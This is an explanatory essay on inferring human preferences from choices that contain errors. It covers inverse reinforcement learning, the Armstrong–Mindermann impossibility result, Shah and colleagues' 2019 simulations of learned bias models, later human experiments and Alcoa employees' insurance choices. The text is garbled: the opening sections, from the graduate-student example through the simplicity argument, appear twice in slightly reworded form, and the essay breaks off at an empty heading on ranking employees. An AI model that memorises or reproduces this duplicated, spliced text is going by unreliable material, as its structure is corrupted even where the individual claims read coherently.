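# Are human decision errors stable enough across domains to be learned once?

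## Inferring what people want when their choices contain errors

Economists and computer scientists both infer what people want from their choices, but this method goes wrong when the choices contain mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month ahead, expects the work to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed that the student's behavior reflected their preferences would conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. The more likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take.

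An observer who knew that this student underestimates writing time could correct for it and infer that the student wants to finish the paper. But nobody can measure every error a person makes in every part of life. One proposal is to model a person's errors on tasks where the goal is clear, then use that model to infer what the person wants from their choices elsewhere. This works only if people make the same errors in different settings.

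In machine learning, this inference problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, whereas the inverse problem is to infer the reward from behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the method and its counterpart in economics, the largest published use is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice is a relatively easy case because most people drive to work reasonably well. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2015 essay that simple assumptions about error are good enough in narrow domains like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

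### Wants, and the procedure that acts on them

We can split behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a numerical value to each outcome or state, representing what the person wants. The planner is the procedure, errors included, by which the person turns wants and beliefs into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where the planner p takes the reward function R and produces the policy π, a full list of what the person does in every situation. The observer sees only π. For the student, R puts a high value on a finished paper and p includes a bad estimate of writing time.

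To get from π back to R, the observer has to assume something about p. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, in the form of the Boltzmann model:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, V(a) is that option's true value to the person, and the sum runs over all the available options b. The number beta (β) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When two options differ in value by 1, a person with a beta of 0 chooses between them at random, a person with a beta of 1 takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with a beta of 5 takes it more than 99 per cent of the time. Economists derived the same formula, which they call the multinomial logit, from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists suppose that the chooser is responding to things the observer cannot see, so sensible choices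 look random from outside.

The model allows for random mistakes but not for systematic bias, which pushes choices in a predictable direction. At any beta above zero, the model assumes that people choose the better option most often, so an observer using it infers that whatever a person chooses most often is what they value most. Any systematic bias therefore becomes part of the inferred reward. Suppose the student can begin each paper either four or six weeks ahead, and begins four weeks ahead on nine papers out of ten. The odds of 9 to 1 imply that beta times the difference in value is about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). An observer who assumes a beta of 1 concludes that the late start is worth 2.2 more than the early one, while an observer who assumes the student is very erratic, with a beta of 0.1, concludes that it is worth 22 more. No beta above zero would lead an observer to conclude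 that the student would be better off starting early, and watching another hundred papers would only make the observer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

The harm from treating a biased person as merely noisy is hard to measure on real people, because nobody has an independent record of what they want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose rewards they had set. They gave these simulated people errors such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated fear of losses, then inferred the rewards from the behaviour. Treating the errors as noise could give a worse estimate than keeping the initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it does not look far enough ahead to register a distant one. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward cannot be much bigger.

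When the observer had the correct model of the error, most kinds of error, at some settings, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In the paper's driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way regardless of how much they cared about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference. A good error model would therefore be very useful if one could be found.

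### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the planner and the reward cannot be learned together from behaviour without further assumptions, however large the record. They showed that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π.

The student's behaviour is therefore consistent with wanting a finished paper, wanting an unfinished one, or wanting nothing at all, each paired with a different planner. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly. Whatever an assistant with no further assumptions does for the person, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

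In most of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple hypotheses, the usual scientific way to dismiss silly ones, does not rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward, and the silly pairs have very short programs. One pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does, so that every action is perfectly rational. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account has to contain far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine.

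The paper presents this last step as a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language one picks. The weaker claim about opposites seems to me much harder to reject. If we start with a sensible planner and reward, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, but the inferred wants are exactly backwards.

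## Inferring what people want when their choices contain errors

Economists and computer scientists try to infer what people want from what they choose, but this method goes wrong when the choices contain mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month ahead, expects the work to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed these choices contained no mistakes would conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. The more likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take.

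An observer who knew that this student underestimates writing time could correct for the error and infer that the student wants to finish the paper. But nobody can measure every error in every part of a person's life. One proposal is to measure a person's errors on tasks where the goal is clear, then use a model of those errors to interpret the person's choices elsewhere. This works only if people make the same kinds of errors in different settings.

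In machine learning, this inference problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a numerical reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and trains a system to maximise it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the method and its counterpart in economics, identifies Google Maps as the largest published use. A model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice is an easy case because most people drive to work tolerably well. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argued in a 2015 essay that simple assumptions about error are good enough for narrow domains like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

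### Wants, and the procedure that acts on them

It helps to split behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each outcome or state a number for how much the person wants it. The planner is the procedure, errors included, by which the person turns wants and beliefs into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π. The planner p takes the reward function R and produces the policy π, a full list of what the person does in every situation. The observer sees only π. For the student, R puts a high value on a finished paper and p includes a bad estimate of writing time.

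To get from π back to R, the observer has to assume something about p. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, in the form of the Boltzmann model:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, V(a) is that option's true value to the person, and the sum runs over all the options b on offer. Beta (β) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, a person with a beta of 0 chooses between them at random, one with a beta of 1 takes the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and one with a beta of 5 takes it more than 99 per cent of the time. The same formula is used in economics, where it is called the multinomial logit and interpreted differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that the chooser is responding to things the observer cannot see, so sensible choices look random from outside.

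The model allows for random mistakes but not for systematic bias, which pushes choices in a predictable direction. As long as beta is above zero, the model assumes that people most often choose the option they value most, so an observer who uses it has to infer values from the most frequent choice. Suppose the student can begin each paper either four or six weeks ahead, and begins four weeks ahead on nine papers out of ten. Odds of 9 to 1 imply that beta times the difference in value is about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). An observer who assumes a beta of 1 concludes that the later start is worth 2.2 more than the earlier one. One who assumes the student is very erratic, with a beta of 0.1, concludes that it is worth 22 more. If the student would in fact be better off starting earlier, no positive beta would lead the observer to that answer, and watching another hundred papers would only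 make the observer more certain of the wrong one, because the bias is counted as part of the inferred reward.

It is hard to measure how much harm this does to inferences about real people, because nobody has an independent record of what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose rewards they had set. They gave these simulated people errors such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated fear of losses, then inferred the rewards from the behaviour. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than keeping the initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it does not plan far enough ahead to consider a distant one. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward cannot be much bigger.

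A good error model would be very useful, if one could be obtained. When the observer had the correct model of the error, most kinds of error, at some settings, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In the driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way however much the driver cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference.

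### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the planner and the reward cannot be learned together from behaviour without further assumptions, however large the record. Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π.

The student's behaviour is therefore consistent with wanting a finished paper, wanting an unfinished one, or wanting nothing at all, each paired with its own planner. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows π perfectly. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a related result, that a person with a fixed misperception of outcomes can act exactly like an unbiased person in a different environment.

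Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that scientists' usual preference for simple hypotheses does not rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward, and the absurd pairs have very short programs. One pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person in fact does, which makes every action perfectly rational. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account has to contain far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine.

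Armstrong and Mindermann say that the claim that sensible accounts are always longer is a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. Their point about opposites is harder to dismiss. If an observer starts with a sensible planner and reward, reverses the sign of the reward, and has the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, but the inferred wants are exactly backwards. To rule this out, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions.

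Christiano reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer could do with a complete table of a person's behaviour and unlimited computing power. A perfectly accurate model of that behaviour would also reproduce the person's mistakes. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because without it a system cannot identify which parts of the behaviour to discard.

### Measuring errors where the goal is known

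Now suppose the observer knows the goal on some tasks. A chess player, for example, is normally trying to win. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) give a more useful case in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In some retail energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and it is safe to assume that buyers would rather pay less for a given quantity. When the tariffs are complicated, buyers often fail to choose the cheapest. Under that assumption, R is known and choosing a more expensive tariff is an error, so the observer can fit a planner to the errors. The observer then turns to a task with an unknown goal and looks for the reward function that, combined with the fitted planner, reproduces the person's behavior. The tariff choice is the source task and the new one is the target task.

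In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) applied this two-step method to mistaken beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls. They recommend fitting the beliefs on several tasks with known rewards, because with only one task, the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the user did. In a study of 12 people steering a simulated lunar lander, the fitted beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the software could use them to help the players land. The method assumes the beliefs are fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine. The carry-over is modest, from one stretch of play to another in the same game.

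An observer who uses errors learned on one task to interpret choices on another must make the stronger assumption that the planner is the same on both. How a planner acts on one reward function does not logically limit how it acts on another; the student may judge chess positions well but misjudge how long writing takes. The observer must also be right about the person's goal on the first task, since a chess player who is letting a child win is not making mistakes. Shah and colleagues assumed a constant planner in their own simulations but warned that real people probably have different biases for different tasks, because they may use rules of thumb specific to a domain. Experimenters can check the assumption of a constant planner by giving the same people two tasks with known goals and seeing whether the errors on one predict the errors on the other.

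### What "stable" can mean

Researchers who call a bias stable may mean different things. They may have repeated the same test months later, which checks stability over time. They may have compared two tests of the same bias, such as a questionnaire and a set of lotteries, which checks stability across measures. Or they may have tested for the bias in more than one domain (an area of life or type of outcome, such as health, investment or recreation), which checks stability across domains. The carry-over proposal needs this third kind, and a person can give the same answers to the same test every year without showing the same bias in other domains.

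A bias can be stable across domains in rank or in level. Suppose three people underestimate how long writing will take, so that the work overruns their estimates by 20, 40 and 60 per cent, and the same three overrun by 5, 10 and 15 per cent on home repairs. Their biases have rank stability, because the three stay in the same order, but not level stability, because the size of each person's bias changes. These figures would be useful evidence to a psychologist looking for a personality trait, but a system that corrects estimates needs level stability. If the third person expects a repair to take ten days, the correction learned from writing predicts sixteen, and the true figure is eleven and a half. Conversely, a group's average bias can stay the same while its members change rank, and then a correction based on the average is accurate for the group as a whole but for hardly any of its members.

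A whole population may also share only the mathematical form of an error. For example, everyone's work might overrun by some constant percentage, but the percentage might vary from person to person and from task to task. A system could then reuse the formula but would have to estimate the percentage for each person and task. The formula is still useful by itself. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer that assumed the right type of error but the wrong degree of it often did much better than one that assumed random noise.

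In psychological testing, reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that is not random measurement error. Convergent validity is how closely measures of the same thing agree. Low reliability can make a stable bias look unstable. If half the variation on each of two tests is random error, the tests will correlate at only about 0.5 even when the underlying bias is identical.

### Preference or mistake

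Much of the evidence on stability concerns attitudes to risk and delay, which may not be errors. A person who turns down a good bet may be miscalculating or may just dislike risk. If they dislike risk, that preference belongs in the reward function, and a system that "corrected" it would be overruling the person.

The Allais paradox shows how hard it is to separate errors from preferences. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. These two preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, but the theory doesn't identify which one to drop. Some economists treat the pattern as a distortion of probabilities and remove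 it by calculation. Infante and colleagues question where the error is, since the choosers have just read the probabilities and, if asked the chance of getting nothing in the first gamble, would presumably say "one per cent". Armstrong and Mindermann note from earlier experiments on the same problem that people also disagree about which answer is rational.

Choices about delayed outcomes are no easier to interpret. The discount rate (k) measures how fast an outcome loses value for a person as it is delayed, and a high rate may reflect poor self-control or a settled lack of interest in the distant future. Preference reversals look more like mistakes. Shah and colleagues give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take $100 at once over $110 the next day. These choices are inconsistent by the usual standard, but it remains open whether the patient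 choice or the impatient one was the mistake.

The stability of risk attitudes and discount rates across domains is only indirect evidence about the stability of errors. Someone who takes risks with money but avoids them with health may have a bias that affects only one domain, or may reasonably want different things in each. Tests with correct answers provide more direct evidence, though they cover fewer of the decisions people make.

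Infante and colleagues object to what they call preference purification, the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences the person would have had without them. They argue that it pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no account of that agent. In one experiment they cite, students who had just received a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but that does not make either figure the true value. They also imagine a man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control, he may find no decisive reason to favour either. He then has no hidden preference to recover,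 and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues had criticised, replied. In *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The econ within or the econ above*, a later defence of purification, tries to do without the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another. Coherence alone would not settle the price of the mug, since a person could be coherent at either figure. Infante and colleagues allow a more modest version of purification, in which an economist adjusts inconsistent choices to fit a convenient model without claiming to have found what the person really wanted.

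Their objection creates a problem for measuring errors on one task and using those measurements to correct choices on another. The tariff case makes a good source task because price ranks the options independently of anyone's judgement. The target tasks have no such ranking, which is why anyone would want to infer the preference. A correction may be accurate on every task where an experimenter can check it, yet on a choice like Joe's there may be no preference for it to recover.

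## A simulated experiment that learned errors from tasks with known goals

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn a person's errors on some tasks and use that knowledge on others. They used simulated agents in place of people and set the agents' rewards themselves. Their paper is still the clearest statement of the idea. By 2019, deep learning had replaced many hand-written models with networks trained on data, and researchers often suggested doing the same for models of human bias.

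Hand-written models of bias can lead to strange conclusions. An observer who attributes the student's lateness to giving the present too much weight might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that deletes the half-finished paper so that the student can have the "joy" of writing it again.

### Two earlier methods

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specified the biases by hand. Some of their simulated agents discount hyperbolically, so an outcome that would be worth V immediately is valued at V / (1 + kd) when it is d steps away, where k is the discount rate. Suppose k is 1, and a walker can eat at a doughnut shop (worth 6) or at a vegetarian café (worth 10) two steps further on. Four steps before the shop, the walker values the doughnut at 1.2 and the café at about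 1.4, and so heads for the café. One step before the shop, the doughnut is valued at 3 and the café at only 2.5, so the walker stops for a doughnut. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" agent does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Their program tested many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise against the agent's walks. One agent ate doughnuts on two outings and reached the café on a third by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this agent preferred the café, whereas a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent guessed that it preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is hard to distinguish from an even split. Agreement with human guesses is also a weak test, and Evans and colleagues made finding a better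 one a priority.

Reddy and colleagues came closer to learning errors once and reusing them. Their lunar lander players steered as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the physics that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real game. The software inferred where a player expected a keypress to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. Because some players had to try the assisted game first, the researchers helped each player using beliefs fitted to earlier players. When they later fitted beliefs to each player alone, they got the same result. This suggests that the players shared an error, but the comparison was coarse because the method chose among 100 random combinations of physics settings, and game speed mattered far more than the other settings.

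They inferred full reward functions only for simulated users. In a related simulation, some users confused the controls in the same way everywhere on a grid, while others confused them differently in different places. The second kind of confusion was much harder to learn, even though each user's confusion stayed the same from task to task.

### What the observer has to assume

Shah and colleagues gave the planner both a reward function and a world model, which describes the available moves and their effects.

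They assumed that the person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This assumption rules out many absurd planners, because a planner invented to fit one environment will usually fail in the next. The reversed explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann described remains possible, because it fits every environment equally well.

To exclude it, Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions. In one, the observer knows the reward function for some of the tasks. In the other, the observer knows none of the reward functions but assumes that the person is close to optimal.

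### Training the planner, then freezing it

Algorithm 1 uses the known rewards. It represents the planner as a neural network f with adjustable weights θ, and it measures the mismatch L between the network's policy and the agent's real policy π. It then solves two problems in turn, where w is the world model and r is the reward function:

Source tasks: find the θ that minimises L(f(w, r; θ), π), with r known.

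Target tasks: find the r that minimises L(f(w, r; θ), π), with θ fixed.

On the source tasks, the network receives the layout and the true reward and produces a policy. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring this policy closer to the agent's behaviour, until the network makes much the same mistakes as the agent. It then freezes the weights. On each target task, the algorithm starts with an estimated reward, runs the network, compares the resulting policy with the agent's behaviour, and adjusts the estimate.

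Suppose the agent often stops at a small reward on the way to a large one. If training goes well, the network learns to do the same. Then, when the agent stops at a small reward on a target task, the observer can allow for a larger reward further on. An observer who assumed good planning would tend to rule that out.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards to learn from, so it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents on invented tasks. It then uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards behind the real agent's behaviour, and adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to fit that behaviour more closely. When Shah and colleagues left out the training on optimal agents, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the attainable reward on average.

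### The grids and the agents

Each task was a randomly generated grid of 14 by 14 squares, with walls on up to half of them and a reward or penalty on seven. An agent could stay put or move one square, but a move sometimes slipped sideways. An optimal agent values each move by a standard equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in square s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. T gives the chance of landing in each next square s′, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ from there. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Value iteration solves the equation by applying it repeatedly, which spreads the value of distant rewards back across the grid.

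Shah and colleagues built their biased agents by altering this calculation. The myopic agent looked only a few steps ahead. The overconfident agent exaggerated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, so it took short routes beside large penalties. The underconfident agent made wide detours around the penalties. The other three agents were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and an agent with no bias. Each of the six had one version with Boltzmann noise and one without.

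The researchers repeated every experiment with 10 random seeds. Each run used 8,000 demonstrations from one type of agent. Algorithm 1 trained its planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. To score an inferred reward, they found the optimal plan for it and calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward that plan would earn.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent, regardless of the real agent's bias. They also ran an exact version of value iteration that assumed no bias and needed no trained network.

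### When learning helped

| Simulated agent | Learned from known rewards (%) | Assumed Boltzmann (%) | Assumed optimal (%) | Exact planner, no bias assumed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unbiased | 86.9 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 91.1 | 74.4 | 86.4 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 91.8 | 77.1 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 81.0 | 77.0 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
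| Underconfident | 86.7 | 74.7 | 88.0 | 98.9 |
| Unbiased, noisy | 91.4 | 90.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 98.5 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated discounter, noisy | 98.8 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 48.0 |
| Myopic, noisy | 95.6 | 90.8 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 79.2 | 84.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 91.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 92.1 |
| Average | 89.5 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 71.9 |

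Learning the planner from known rewards gave the highest average, 89.5 per cent. Algorithm 2 averaged 86.4 per cent. Assuming a Boltzmann agent gave an average of 79.7 per cent, and assuming an optimal agent gave 67.0 per cent.

Much of this advantage came from handling noise. On the six noise-free agents, the learned planner and the assumption of optimality both averaged 86.6 per cent. Assuming optimality failed badly on some of the noisy agents, probably because the observer had to find a reward that made every stray move worthwhile. On the noisy agents, nearly all of the learned planner's lead over the Boltzmann assumption came from the two hyperbolic discounters. An observer who knew only whether an agent was noisy, and used that to choose between the two fixed assumptions, would have averaged about 85.7 per cent. Learning the particular bias added about four points.

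With the overconfident agents, learning did worse than a fixed assumption. On the noisy one, learning reached 79.2 per cent, against 84.1 per cent for the Boltzmann assumption. Each figure has a standard error of 2.3 points, so this gap could be due to chance. The gap is clearer on the noise-free overconfident agent, where learning reached 82.1 per cent, against 87.5 per cent for assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 1 sometimes trails Algorithm 2 because it does not start from a network trained on optimal behaviour, which would have suited most of these agents as a starting point.

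The neural network was a larger problem. For the unbiased agent, the exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the attainable reward and the learned planner 86.9 per cent. That 11-point loss is bigger than the learned planner's average lead over the Boltzmann assumption. Although the exact planner ignored the agents' biases, it also beat the learned planner on all five biased, noise-free agents.

This happened partly because the scoring was lenient. An agent that eventually reaches the best square and stays there reveals where that square is, even if it takes an odd route, and an observer who knows the location can plan almost perfectly. Among the noise-free agents, the exact planner did worst on the myopic one, which may never notice the best square. A wrong model of bias might lower the score much more in a task where people had to trade off several goals.

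The researchers also moved the walls and tested how well each inferred planner and reward predicted the agent's next moves. For the unbiased agent, Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point predicted 72.4 per cent of moves, Algorithm 1 predicted 62.0 per cent, and the exact planner predicted 25.7 per cent. Yet that version of Algorithm 2 had recovered only 2.6 per cent of the reward, while the exact planner had recovered 98.1 per cent. High accuracy is difficult on a grid because several moves are often equally good, but the result still shows that a method can predict moves better while recovering less of the reward. This matters because with real people an experimenter can usually check only the predictions.

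### The bias stayed the same by design

The researchers programmed each agent to have the same bias in all 8,000 tasks. The same random generator produced the tasks with known and unknown rewards, so they differed only in where the walls and rewards fell. The nearest human equivalent would be to measure a student's planning errors on 7,000 papers and use them to interpret how the student approaches the next 1,000. The experiment assumed that errors carry over and tested whether an observer could exploit this.

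Shah and colleagues, who had warned that real biases probably vary by task, call the assumption "very strong". When choosing which biases to simulate, they considered the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge events as likelier when examples come easily to mind. It depends so much on context that they saw no obvious way to reproduce it on a grid, so they used the simpler overconfident and underconfident agents instead. The simulation therefore left out an error that would be especially hard to transfer from one task to another.

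A real person could not supply this much data either. Each demonstration was a full policy, with a choice for each of at least 98 open squares, so the 7,000 training policies contained at least 686,000 choices. An observer could pool data from many people, but would then have to assume that they all make the same errors. Shah and colleagues suggest learning what range of planners to expect, which might reduce the data needed for each new person.

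They also expected better networks to make the method more practical. A better network might recover the 11 points lost to approximation with 2019 networks, but it would not make a person's errors on one task more similar to their errors on another.

### Later tests with real people

Later experiments have found consistent errors in real people, but each studied only one game or simulator. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The game's goal is known, so the researchers could see which actions were mistakes. In all three kitchens they studied, the Boltzmann model predicted people's next actions no better than chance.

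The Boltzmann model failed because it treats each mistake as independent of the others, while the players kept repeating the same ones. Suppose someone takes the longer route to work four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the goal is to reach the office, the model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead applied the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, making a policy's probability proportional to exp(β·J), where J is the policy's expected total reward. After a few moves, the observer can favour the policies that fit that player. In less than three minutes of play, this method predicted people's actions nearly as well as a model trained on far more human data. The observer learned each player's habits from scratch in each game, and the researchers left inferring rewards to future work.

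Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, pooled lunar lander flights by 10 people and trained a network to imitate them. An observer then inferred the goal, the position of the landing pad, from the network's flights. As the observer's model of the players became more accurate, the inferred position did too. The researchers also proved that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference in contrived cases, but they saw no sign of this in the experiment. The observer learned the players' errors in the same game in which it inferred the goal.

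Errors can also change while the task stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the methods of Evans and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues, and Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person's policy is fixed over time. That assumption fails for someone who is still learning a game.

Some errors may come from experience in one place. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) suggest that drivers in North Dakota may learn to watch for ice, while drivers in southern California may learn to ignore it. They estimated such biases from behaviour, but only in simulated drivers. In their simple simulation, a tendency to overlook traffic cones was easier to detect than a tendency to overlook parked cars, because the consequences of hitting a parked car were so severe that even a driver with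 that bias usually paid attention to one.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) treat errors as lapses of attention to particular parts of a task. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but neglect how close the arm comes to a bystander. The robot then asks the person to choose between movements that differ in that respect. In a study of 12 people, these targeted questions recovered the intended reward better than standard ones did, although the researchers told the system which feature needed attention.

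*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) is the closest test of learning a real person's errors and reusing them. The researchers showed 34 people recordings of a simulated car trying to reach an orange ball, and asked them to turn a steering wheel to correct its course. A route-planning program calculated the right correction at each moment. A network learned each person's style, such as turning the wheel too far or too late, from the differences between their corrections and the program's. On a task not used in training, the network's adjustments improved people's corrections by 63 per cent.

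Schrum and colleagues explicitly assume that people give corrections "in a predictable way across different tasks". Their result supports this for similar drives in one simulator, after people had practised with the controls. The learned styles did not correlate statistically significantly with personality scores or driving experience, so a questionnaire probably could not have adequately replaced measuring the errors directly. With 34 people, though, the study could have missed a modest correlation.

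The held-out drive also had the same known goal as the others, so the software never had to infer what a driver wanted. The researchers acknowledge that some drivers might prefer a scenic route to the shortest one. Software trained to treat every departure from the shortest route as an error would override that preference.

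## Six insurance and savings choices by the same employees

Testing whether anything about a person's decisions carries over to another part of life requires records of the same people making different kinds of decision, which experiments in a single game or simulator cannot provide. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) uses the benefit choices of 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium company. Each employee chose health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance for 2004, and decided how to invest their retirement savings. These employees had their own money at stake, whereas much of the research on risk attitudes relies on questionnaires and set tasks (the Basel-Berlin Risk Study uses many of both).

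Like other evidence on risk attitudes, these choices are only indirect evidence about errors. An employee who always buys the most generous cover may be overestimating the chance of falling ill, or may just dislike risk, which is a preference rather than an error.

### What the employees chose between

| Choice | What differed between the options | Chose the safest option (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Health | Five plans, with a deductible (the amount the employee pays before the insurer does) from $3,000 for a family down to nothing | 52 |
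| Prescription drugs | Three plans, with the employee paying 30 to 50 per cent of the price of branded drugs | 66 |
| Dental | Two plans, paying at most $1,000 or $2,000 a year | 70 |
| Short-term disability | Three plans, typically replacing 60 to 100 per cent of wages | 67 |
| Long-term disability | Three plans, typically replacing 50 to 70 per cent of wages | 69 |
| Retirement savings | Share of contributions going into the two safest of 13 funds | 17 (all of it) |

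Within each kind of insurance, the plans differed almost entirely in how much financial risk they left with the employee. Employees could choose a lower deductible without having to change doctors, for example, so Einav and colleagues could rank the options from riskiest to safest without considering employees' other preferences. The sums were large enough to matter, as health claims averaged about $5,200 a year and the cheapest health plan saved about $1,000 in premiums compared with the safest.

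People often keep an old insurance plan for years without thinking about it. This was less of a problem in 2004, because Alcoa replaced all its health, drug and dental plans that year and changed its disability prices. Employees made the five insurance choices on one worksheet in the same enrolment period. But the savings funds stayed the same, and only about a quarter of employees changed their allocation during the year.

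The researchers left out employees with incomplete records, those who had turned down the company's health insurance, and the roughly one-fifth who were not contributing to their retirement accounts. When they added these groups back, the correlations they could still calculate hardly changed.

### Ranking employees against their colleagues

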